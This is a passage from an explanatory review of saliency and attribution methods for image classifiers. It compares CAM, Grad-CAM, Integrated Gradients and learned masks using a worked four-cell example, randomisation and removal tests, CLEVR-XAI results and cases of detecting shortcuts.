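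In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain this difference with two investments. Over ten years, each dollar in the first grows to 1.05 dollars and each dollar in the second grows to 10. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second ends up with 115,000, of which 105,000 comes from the first. The second investment has by far the larger slope, even though the first contributes far more to the total. The investor can use the slopes to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to see where the present total came from.

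In that example, multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives the contribution because the model is linear, but this doesn't work for the four cells. Gradient times input gives A and B zero, since their slopes are zero, and the values add up to 2 instead of 10. Integrated Gradients from a grey baseline gives the same numbers as CAM because its path crosses the part of the function where A and B raise the score.

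Ancona and colleagues argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want contributions. That is probably right for an auditor asking why the classifier made this decision. But an auditor worried about tampering can use the slopes, because they show that a slight change to A or B would have no effect.

### Needed against enough

Four cells have only 16 possible masks, so finding the best one doesn't require gradient descent. With a grey fill, a removed cell contributes 0. Removing either A or B leaves a score of 6, which still beats the rival's 3. Removing both leaves 2, and the rival wins. No other pair changes the decision, so removing A and B is the smallest deletion that does.

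Keeping either A or B alone gives a score of 4, which preserves the decision. Two correct programs for the preservation game could therefore return masks with no cell in common, and neither mask would show that the other cell was also enough.

These masks are consistent with the CAM map. Each cell's points are independent of the other cells, so the values (4, 4, 1, 1) and the rival's score are enough to work out both masks. The masks differ from the CAM map because they also depend on how many points the class needs to win.

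*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a region as sufficient if keeping only that region leaves the prediction within a chosen tolerance of the original. A region is necessary if removing it brings the prediction within that tolerance of the baseline, which is the model's prediction when everything is missing. The paper proposes searching for one region of limited size that does well on a weighted average of the two criteria. With a limit of two cells, that region here is A and B. Keeping only these cells leaves the probability at 0.993, and removing them lowers it to 0.27.

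The paper also describes a result from work on logical models. A deletion that changes the decision has to remove part of every sufficient region, since any left intact would preserve the decision. With a grey fill, A and B are each sufficient, so the deletion has to include both.

That reasoning assumes that restoring more of the image never undoes a decision. Kelly and Chockler (2025) show in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* that this assumption can fail for real classifiers. They found a small set of pixels that was enough for a ResNet-50 to return "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the network labelled the whole photograph "ladybug". For such a classifier, an auditor can't derive the deletion mask from the preservation masks and has to search for it separately.

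The size of the region also depends on what it has to preserve. In another of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a very small region was enough for the label "washbasin", but the network's confidence was only 0.04, against 0.6 for the whole photograph. When they required the region to restore the original confidence and its removal to change the label, it covered 82% of the image. Both regions are correct answers, but a heat map of the first would suggest a very local decision and one of the second a diffuse decision.

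### Choice of baseline or fill

So far, missing cells have been grey. If they are black instead, each removed cell contributes 2 points, because darkness raises this classifier's score for the class. Removing A or B then lowers the score by only 2, and removing C or D raises it by 1. Removing both A and B gives the lowest score of any deletion, 6, so no deletion changes the decision.

The preservation game also has an odd answer. The smallest region that preserves the decision contains no cells, because an entirely black image scores 8, which beats the rival. Kelly and Chockler's definition explicitly allows an empty explanation when the fully masked image keeps its original label. An auditor can learn something about the fill from an empty mask, but very little about the photograph.

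Integrated Gradients changes in the same way. With a grey baseline, C and D get +1 each. With a black baseline, they get −1 each, because each adds 1 point where a black cell would have added 2. Both maps satisfy completeness, since each adds up to the image's score minus the baseline's, which is 10 − 0 for grey and 10 − 8 for black.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses an even smaller example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to x₂, because x₁ is already 1. Both answers are valid because each explains the change in f from its own baseline.

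In the four-cell example, a good reason to prefer the grey baseline is that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero. The grey image scores 0, which gives a probability of 0.05, while the black image scores 8, which gives 0.99. Checking a baseline's score takes one run of the classifier and would catch the mistake of assuming that black always means "nothing there".

The check does not settle every case. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level is 0 and the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the warning, although that level would be fatal. The article considers several other baselines for images, each with a drawback. A blurred baseline, for example, has the same weakness with smooth regions as a blur-based mask.

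Another option is to average the maps from several baselines. Averaging the grey and black maps here gives (3, 3, 0, 0), which makes C and D look irrelevant. Each matters in both comparisons, but their values have opposite signs and cancel out. An auditor would learn more from the two separate maps.

### Choice of output explained

Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and that amount can vary from image to image. If h(x) is any function of the image, then

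exp(S_c + h(x)) / Σ_j exp(S_j + h(x)) = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

because the factor exp(h(x)) appears in every term and cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what this means for gradient maps. The gradient of each class score changes by the gradient of h, which can be anything, while the classifier gives exactly the same probabilities for every image.

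We can see the effect on the four cells by adding 16 ReLU(0.5 − x), summed over the cells, to the scores of both classes. Only D is darker than grey, so both scores rise by 16 × 0.25 = 4. The class now scores 14 against 7 instead of 10 against 3, and its probability is still 0.999. But CAM's value for D rises from 1 to 5, so the map is now (4, 4, 1, 5) and D is the top cell. The gradient at D changes from −4 to −20, which makes D five times as salient as C.

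In the network, the change adds 16 to the weight of the third feature map for both classes. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, describe this kind of change for any network with average pooling and a final linear layer, and show that it can reverse signs. Subtracting 8 from the weight of the first feature map for both classes changes the CAM map to (−16, −8, −1, 1), again with the same probabilities. Grad-CAM's ReLU would then set everything except D to zero.

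In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) moved Grad-CAM's maps on a real VGG-19 in this way without changing the network's probabilities.

This can matter even when nobody has tampered with the network. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for two networks that differ only by a shift shared by all the class scores. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could therefore produce the same outputs but very different score gradients.

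Score gradients nevertheless often have a recognisable structure, and Srinivas and Fleuret offer a possible reason. A class score can also measure how typical an image is of that class. When they trained networks to make this measure match the real distribution of images more closely, the gradients became more structured and explanatory, and worsening the match had the opposite effect. If they are right, a clear gradient map may partly show what images of the class look like, and an auditor could mistake that for what distinguishes the class from other classes.

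Learned masks are affected only if they use the class score. Fong and Vedaldi's masks minimise the softmax probability, which the shift leaves unchanged for every edited image, so the masks stay the same. The later method of Fong and colleagues maximises the class score. Suppose it may keep one cell and fills the rest with grey. Before the shift it would keep A or B, which each score 4, and after the shift it would keep D, which scores 5. But the rival class scores 7 on the image with only D kept, so the mask with the highest class score does not preserve the classifier's decision.

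Explaining the probability avoids the problem but has two drawbacks. Simonyan and colleagues noted that a probability can rise just because other scores fall. Its gradient is also tiny when the classifier is confident. Among the four cells, it is about 0.004 at C and −0.004 at D, compared with 4 and −4 for the class score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that attribution methods are often presented without specifying whether they explain the probability or the class score. In its tests, CAM-based methods tended to do better on probabilities and methods that integrate gradients did better on class scores, so no single convention suits them all.

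A better remedy is to explain the difference between two class scores, as in the cow and sheep example, because any shift shared by both scores cancels. After the shift, the class's CAM is (4, 4, 1, 5) and the rival's is (0, 0, 0, 4), leaving out the rival's constant of 3. Subtracting the rival's CAM from the class's restores the original (4, 4, 1, 1). These values sum to 10, and subtracting the constant gives the winning margin of 7. The difference between the two gradients is still (0, 0, 4, −4).

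Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove the corresponding result for HiResCAM. Adding the same map, whatever it is, to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged, and subtracting one class's map from another's removes the added map. With more than two classes, the differences between the chosen class's map and each of the others together determine the chosen class's probability. A single difference explains only why the classifier scored the chosen class higher than that one other class.

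An auditor who wants a single map can subtract the average over all classes instead. *Not Just a Black Box* suggested a version of this in 2016, subtracting from each weight its average across the classes. Oh and Noh train a second final layer that gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each class, and they take their maps from this layer, although the original one still makes the decision. Their maps are therefore less suitable for an audit than a difference map, which uses the original scores.

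Taking the difference only specifies which output to explain. The gradient of the difference still marks C and D, its class activation map still gives more weight to A and B, and Integrated Gradients still depends on the baseline.

### What the example leaves out

Each cell's value here depends only on its own brightness. In a real network, receptive fields overlap, so a cell's value can also depend on pixels under its neighbours. Suppose A and B each take the average brightness of the two, 2.5. Both still contribute 4 points, so the CAM map doesn't change. But filling A with grey now lowers the score by only 2, and filling B with grey doesn't lower it at all, because A keeps the average high enough. Integrated Gradients from grey gives A 5 points and B 3. CAM, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all agreed in the original example with a grey baseline, but they differ once the receptive fields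 overlap in this way.

A coarse grid can hide the pattern altogether. If the last layer had one cell over A and C and another over B and D, each cell would contribute 5 points and the CAM would be uniform. The pixel gradient would still mark C and D but not A and B.

The cells in the original example also don't interact, which is why CAM's values predict the effect of every deletion with a grey fill. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, can all predict the effect of removing every set of inputs only when the model behaves linearly. One number per input can't fully describe how inputs combine, so on a deep network even maps that use the same output and baseline can disagree.

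## Do the maps mark what the classifier has learned and uses?

In the four-cell example, anyone can check a map against the formula for the class score. A real network has millions of weights, so researchers have to test its heat maps indirectly. They destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes, or they remove the highest-ranked pixels and see whether the score falls. They also build images where they know which object determines the answer.

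### Randomising the network

If a map looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned, the map cannot explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. The better known one randomises the weights:

1. Make a heat map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and make the map again.
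3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

The other test trains a second network of the same design on the same images with shuffled labels. This network has to memorise the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of the properly trained network.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, since its maps did not change even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps, so a sharp outline of a bird is not evidence that a map describes the classifier.

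Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the summary suggests. One of the measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch. On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed near the top of the range, as did the SSIM of the two methods that failed. Coarse, smooth maps may tend to have a high SSIM, but then whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure used.

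The Integrated Gradients map still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers were randomized, and its ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But with the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average derivative by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so its map can look similar even after the classifier's weights are randomized. Suppose four pixels differ from the baseline by 1, 1, 10 and 10, and their average derivatives are 0.2, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.2. The map is (0.2, −0.3, 3, −2). If randomizing the weights changes the derivatives to 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.3, the map becomes (0.3, 0.2, −2, 3). The last two pixels have switched signs, but they are still by far the brightest in a display that ignores signs.

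Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed this by leaving out the multiplication. The maps then looked random from about the third stage of randomisation, and their SSIM was roughly half that of the maps with multiplication. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier, although Integrated Gradients loses completeness without it.

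### Does a failed randomisation test condemn the method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit. If the trained network also uses the digit, the two networks' maps should look alike, and the similarity does not count against the method.

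They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on such pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. In the examples they show, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients marked only the espresso in the fine-tuned network and both photographs in a random one.

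These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on the learned weights. But its maps can mark the relevant object without explaining why the network chose one class over another. The maps that Nie and colleagues made for a photograph of a cat, for example, barely differed from one class to another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. The first is that noise helps a method pass. For two patches A and B, SSIM is

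SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots every time would therefore get an excellent result. Plain gradient maps are noisy, so their pass is partly a reward for noise.

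The second objection is that the test randomises the top layers first, while the lower layers still work as trained. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more of their trained behaviour. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores before and after were still clearly correlated.

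This second objection explains why a good map may change slowly at first. But a good map should still have changed by the time all the layers are random, and guided backpropagation's had not.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test in response, in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The smooth version randomises the network's layers from the bottom up and averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Gradient methods then did worse, and guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore biases the test but explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

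Their efficient version randomises the whole network at once and avoids comparing two maps. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. With ξ as the entropy, e as the original map and ê as the map of the random network, the result is

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

A positive q means that the map became more complex when the network lost what it had learned. This increase is reasonable to expect, but it does not show that the original map marked the right pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise calls the original tests necessary but not sufficient.

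### Randomisation tests of learned masks

Researchers have tried the weight-randomisation test on learned masks, though less thoroughly than on gradients. Fong and colleagues randomised VGG-16 layer by layer, from the last to the first, and optimised a new mask at each stage, using an objective that combined preservation and deletion. Their example images show that the masks changed markedly. Optimising a mask for one image runs the classifier at every step, so some change was to be expected.

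Phang and colleagues ran the randomisation test on trained maskers for a ResNet-50, and the masks became less similar to the originals as more of the classifier's layers were randomised. Passing the test is weak evidence here, because their masker takes the classifier's activations as input, and random weights scramble those activations. A masker that had merely learned to find objects from the activations would also change its output. A masker like Dabkowski and Gal's no longer uses the classifier after training, so randomising the classifier could not affect its maps unless someone retrained the masker.

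*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) tested related methods, which score features by removing them from the input. When all the network's weights were randomized, the correlation between the new maps and the originals fell to nearly zero. This makes it more plausible that per-image masks would pass this test, but it does not replace a large test of the masks themselves.

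### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

Randomisation can show that a map depends on the network, but not that it marks the pixels the classifier uses. Removal tests check this by deleting the pixels with the highest values in the map. If the classifier uses those pixels, its score should fall quickly.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) describes the usual deletion and insertion tests. The deletion test removes image regions from the hottest to the coldest on the map and records the class probability after each step. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores regions in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the probability curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

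For the four-cell classifier, the test result depends strongly on the fill. With a grey fill, removing the cells in CAM's order (A, B, C, D) lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.95, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, and the area under the curve is 0.47. In gradient saliency's order (C, D, A, B), the probability stays above 0.99 until A is removed, and the area is 0.81. With a black fill, the areas are 0.98 and almost 1.00, so the test barely distinguishes the two maps.

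A deletion score favours methods that define importance by the effect of removing parts of the image. Gradient saliency therefore scores poorly when the removed parts are filled with grey, even though its map is correct.

Scores for different networks are not directly comparable, because a classifier that is usually very confident has a higher curve than a less confident one, even if their maps are equally good. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore rescale each model's average curve by its minimum and maximum before computing the area under it.

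Removal and randomisation tests can rank methods in opposite orders. When Binder and colleagues removed regions by blurring them, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This may be because guided backpropagation marks contiguous edges and textures. Removing these destroys an object more effectively than removing scattered dots, whether or not the map reflects the choice of class.

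### ROAR and ROAD

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in every image with the average colour, then trains a new network on the altered images. Like DiffROAR, the variant that Shah and colleagues used, it retrains so that the network is tested on the same kind of images it learned from. If the new network's accuracy falls further than after random removal, the top-ranked pixels carried information that the remaining ones could not replace.

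*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) reports that the original ROAR study found gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation no better than a random ranking. This is weaker evidence against those methods than it seems, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar and a new network can often infer scattered missing pixels from the ones around them. ROAR therefore scores a map lower for marking isolated pixels, even if the original classifier relied on them.

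Phang and colleagues' results show another way ROAR can mislead. They used ROAR to compare masks learned for one fixed classifier with masks learned while the classifier kept training. Accuracy fell steeply with both, and further with the second kind. But the second kind marks what any classifier could use, so an auditor who chose the method with the better ROAR result would choose the less suitable map.

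Retraining can also introduce a new clue. If a map always marks the whole dog, removing the marked pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to identify dogs from the outline. Its accuracy may then stay high even though the map marked the right pixels, so the test can underrate a good map.

ROAD (Remove and Debias) is a later test that is meant to hide the outline of the removed pixels. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Where the neighbours are missing too, it solves a system of linear equations to find all the values together. This makes the edges of the gap much harder to see. ROAD also skips the retraining, so the auditor tests the original classifier, which is the one the maps are meant to explain.

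Like a blur, this fill barely removes smooth evidence such as a clear sky. In a large gap, it produces a smooth patch that the classifier may never have seen in training. ROAD reduces the bias from the mask's outline, but the choice of fill can still affect the ranking.

### Masks and the circularity of removal tests

Learned masks have an unfair advantage in these tests because they are optimised for almost the same quantity that the tests measure. Fong and Vedaldi drew boxes around the most strongly highlighted parts of several kinds of map, blurred the contents and looked for the smallest box that suppressed the class. On average, their masks needed the smallest boxes at all four levels of suppression, from 80% to 99%. But they had also used blur to find the masks, so the result mostly shows that the optimisation worked.

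Phang and colleagues noticed a similar effect. They cropped each image to a box around the mask and enlarged the crop, and their measure gave better scores for a smaller box and a higher class probability. Among maskers trained with a single objective, one trained to keep the class recognisable in the masked image scored best. They attribute this to the similarity between that objective and the measure.

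The measure also rewards masks that ignore both the photograph and the classifier. A mask that always kept the central half of the image scored −0.09, where lower is better, while the best masker in the comparison of designs scored −0.03. The fixed mask does well because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle.

An auditor can reduce the circularity by testing a mask with a different fill from the one used to find it. A good result on a removal test is more informative for CAM and gradient saliency than for a learned mask, because neither method optimises a removal score. It shows that the map correctly predicts the outcome of an experiment that was not used to make it.

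### Images with a known answer

Tests on synthetic images require neither altered networks nor missing pixels. Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI from computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The program that draws the scene also records which pixels belong to the sphere.

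This is question answering rather than ordinary classification, but it has an advantage for testing maps. The relevant objects in an image depend on the question, so a map cannot do well by always marking the most conspicuous one.

Arras and colleagues tested a Relation Network, which has four convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. It answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. For each method, they measured the share of the total heat that fell on the target object. They also counted how many of the N hottest pixels lay on the target, where N is the number of pixels in the target. The table gives averages over correctly answered simple questions. It includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer according to their contributions.

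| Method | Heat on the target | Hottest pixels on the target | Heat on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 85% | 72% | 96% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 53% | 97% |
| SmoothGrad | 60% | 49% | 73% |
| Guided backpropagation | 58% | 53% | 72% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 58% | 52% | 73% |
| Gradient | 49% | 34% | 66% |
| Gradient times input | 43% | 31% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 17% | 32% |

These results are almost the reverse of those from the randomisation tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which failed those tests, do fairly well here, while Grad-CAM, which passed, comes last. Arras and colleagues argue that randomisation and retraining are too indirectly related to the actual prediction to rank methods reliably.

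However, Grad-CAM scored low because it averages the gradient over all the cells. The Relation Network computes its feature maps before it combines them with the question, so they are the same for every question about a scene. Only the gradient depends on the question, and averaging it discards much of the information about which object the question concerns. The same averaging made Grad-CAM highlight a region its network could not use, but it is harmless in an ordinary ResNet.

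Grad-CAM also has difficulty with small objects. When Arras and colleagues kept only targets of at least 1,000 pixels, the share of Grad-CAM's hottest pixels on the target rose from 17% to 55%, the same as for the plain gradient. The CLEVR-XAI result is therefore a good reason to distrust Grad-CAM for small objects and for networks without pooling, but not to reject it for a ResNet that classifies photographs of large animals.

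The results also depend heavily on each method's settings. Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of each method on the same questions they used to report results. Integrated Gradients reached 71% with the average colour as its baseline but only 27% with black. SmoothGrad put at least 10 percentage points less heat on the target when run with the noise level and number of copies its inventors recommend. An auditor has no known correct answers for tuning these settings and should expect lower accuracy than the table shows.

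Even here, the answer key partly rests on the assumption that the network needs only the target object. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network may have to compare it with the other objects, so heat on a neighbouring cube is not necessarily an error. Arras and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions about colour, where the answer is visible only on the target, and found nearly the same results. This supports the answer key, but the network may still use other objects to decide which one the question means.

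Heat on the empty background is easier to judge, since the background contains no information apart from shadows. Only 3% of the heat from Integrated Gradients fell there, compared with 34% for the plain gradient. Some of the gradient's background heat may be feature leakage, which correctly shows the classifier's sensitivity but counts as an error here.

CLEVR-XAI gives the best evidence that Integrated Gradients with a suitable baseline can find what a network uses. It does not show how learned masks compare, because Arras and colleagues did not test methods that optimise a map for each image.

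### The 2017 comparison of the three families

Fong and Vedaldi compared Grad-CAM, gradient saliency and their learned masks using two tests based on human annotations. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on an object of the requested class. They ran this test on about 20,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. In the box test, which they ran on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a program draws a box around the part of the map with the highest values, and this box must overlap sufficiently with the annotated one.

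| Test | Grad-CAM | Gradient | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, hits, all images | 41.1% | 36.4% | 37.5% |
| Pointing game, hits, difficult images | 30.6% | 28.2% | 30.6% |
| Box error, threshold on value | 48.1% | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| Box error, threshold on energy | 48.0% | 43.9% | 43.1% |
| Box error, threshold on mean | 47.5% | 41.7% | 43.2% |

Grad-CAM ranks first in the pointing game and last in the box test. The pointing game uses only the map's highest point. Grad-CAM's peak covers a whole cell of a coarse grid, and it can be on the object even if the rest of the heat spreads well beyond the object. That spread matters in the box test, where a box that is too large or too small counts as an error.

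Gradient saliency has the opposite pattern. Its highest-scoring pixel may be a stray dot, but many scattered dots can show the object's extent. Learned masks may mark only a face, and they struggle with very small objects, which are common in COCO. These explanations fit the results, but the two tests also used different images, so the difference in scoring may not be the only cause.

The type of threshold also affects how the methods rank. A value threshold keeps the pixels above a chosen fraction of the map's maximum. An energy threshold keeps the hottest pixels that together contain a chosen share of the heat, and a mean threshold keeps those above a chosen multiple of the average. Masks had the lowest error with value and energy thresholds, and gradient saliency had the lowest with mean thresholds. The maps were the same in each case, so a difference of one or two percentage points is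 weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Both tests measure localisation, so if a classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon, a map that marks the spoon counts as a miss even though it is faithful. Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their masks to be especially competitive, because the deletion game searches for a minimal part or a spurious correlation rather than a whole object.

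Later masks, called extremal perturbations, did better. When Fong and colleagues repeated the pointing game on COCO in 2019 with a ResNet-50, these masks scored 56.5%, compared with 57.3% for Grad-CAM and 35.0% for gradient saliency. To give their nearly black-and-white masks a peak, Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes, choosing smaller sizes for COCO because its objects are smaller. On PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6%, while gradient saliency scored 72.3%. A method can therefore score respectably in this game while using almost no information about the classifier.

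### What the tests support on current models

The best evidence for class activation mapping, ahead of any benchmark, is that it splits the class score exactly among the map's cells in networks with average pooling and one linear layer. The randomisation tests are consistent with this. For networks that treat the cells differently, CLEVR-XAI adds to the evidence against Grad-CAM. On a standard vision transformer, the map depends heavily on the settings.

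Jeanneret and colleagues show that a redesigned transformer can recover CAM's exact split of the class score. In their Hindered Transformer, patches do not exchange information through attention, and only the class token collects information from them. The class token also skips the nonlinear step in each block, so the final class score is a sum of contributions from the patches. Pooling merges neighbouring patches in later layers, and the map divides each merged contribution equally among the patches it covers. They report better insertion and deletion results than earlier methods on six datasets, but with some loss of accuracy. The method requires training a new network from scratch, so it does not help an auditor examine an ordinary transformer already in use.

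Gradient saliency clearly depends on the learned weights, but the evidence that it marks what a classifier uses is much weaker. Its results were mediocre on CLEVR-XAI and in Shah and colleagues' tests of networks with ordinary training. Integrated Gradients has better support, provided that the auditor keeps the positive and negative signs and chooses the baseline carefully. The CLEVR-XAI result comes from a 12-layer network and simple scenes, so it may not hold for a large transformer and real photographs.

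Learned masks give the most direct evidence of what the classifier uses in a single decision, especially when the mask still affects the classifier's output with a fill that the optimisation did not use. A masker that produces a map in one pass can get good removal scores and pass a randomisation test even if it mainly finds objects.

The evidence is thinnest on how the families compare on current models. The main randomisation studies, CLEVR-XAI and the 2017 comparison all used largely convolutional networks, not vision transformers. A fair comparison would use all three families to explain the same output of the same transformer, and would include images for which the experimenters know what the network uses. It would also have to report sensitivity, contribution and the effect of removal separately, because a single ranking would favour whichever family defines importance as the test does.

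## Can the maps expose a shortcut the auditor does not know about?

In most tests of faithfulness, the experimenter knows in advance where the map should be bright. An auditor often does not know this and hopes the map will reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. Heat maps have sometimes revealed such shortcuts in real classifiers, but they have done worse in controlled tests, especially when the shortcut was not a visible object in one place.

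### Shortcuts that heat maps have exposed

The best-known case is a classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, a small text credit in the corner of the photograph. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both had excellent accuracy on the PASCAL VOC photographs. For some pictures of horses, the neural network's map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map marked the source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it had gone unnoticed in a widely used dataset of 9,963 images.

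Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing pictures. Removing the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The interpreter was LRP, which measures contribution, as CAM and Integrated Gradients do, but belongs to none of the three families. The classifier was not a convolutional network. The case shows that a contribution map can expose an unsuspected shortcut, but it is only indirect evidence that maps from the three families can.

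The neural network had a shortcut of its own, which people missed when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes. Software had padded the photographs to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. A program that grouped the same maps by similarity later picked out the aeroplane images in which the network used this border. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

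In the second well-known case, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained COVID-19 classifiers using the same approach as several recent papers (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The positive chest X-rays came from publications and websites and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

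To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. They used the negative training X-rays as the baselines. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body. In some X-rays they marked the edges of the image or the diaphragm.

They then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds. They also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and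 vice versa. These networks changed the lungs but also frequently added or removed the letters.

The edits were needed because the map alone could not show that the letters affected the output as expected. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that for complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients, a positive value does not imply that increasing a feature raises the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to it. Similarly, in the four-cell classifier with a black baseline, cell C gets −1, yet brightening it raises the score. The guarantee that DeGrave and colleagues describe, that path methods mark important pixels and no others, therefore means less than it seems to.

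The maps could also reveal a shortcut that a test at another hospital misses. DeGrave and colleagues found that some differences in patient positioning appeared in both of their datasets, so a classifier could rely on them and still do well on the outside data. A map that marks the shoulders could expose that reliance.

Maps appear to have revealed shortcuts in other classifiers too. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), Grad-CAM and SHAP maps suggested that a skin-cancer classifier was using the dark corners of the photographs. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that an LRP-based method revealed that CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, overemphasized text and faces. But researchers cannot tell from such successes how often maps miss a shortcut. To measure that, they have to plant shortcuts themselves.

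### A planted tag, stripe or blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognise dog breeds. They used three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background), each time adding the shortcut to the training images of one class. For bone age, for example, they put the tag on the X-rays of children before puberty.

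A network trained on such images does not necessarily use the tag, so they checked this with a spurious score:

spurious score = P(f(x with the shortcut) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j)

Here f(x) is the label for a clean image x, and j is the class that had the shortcut in training. Suppose the network gives 200 clean X-rays a label other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes the label of 180 of them to "pre-puberty". The spurious score is then 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

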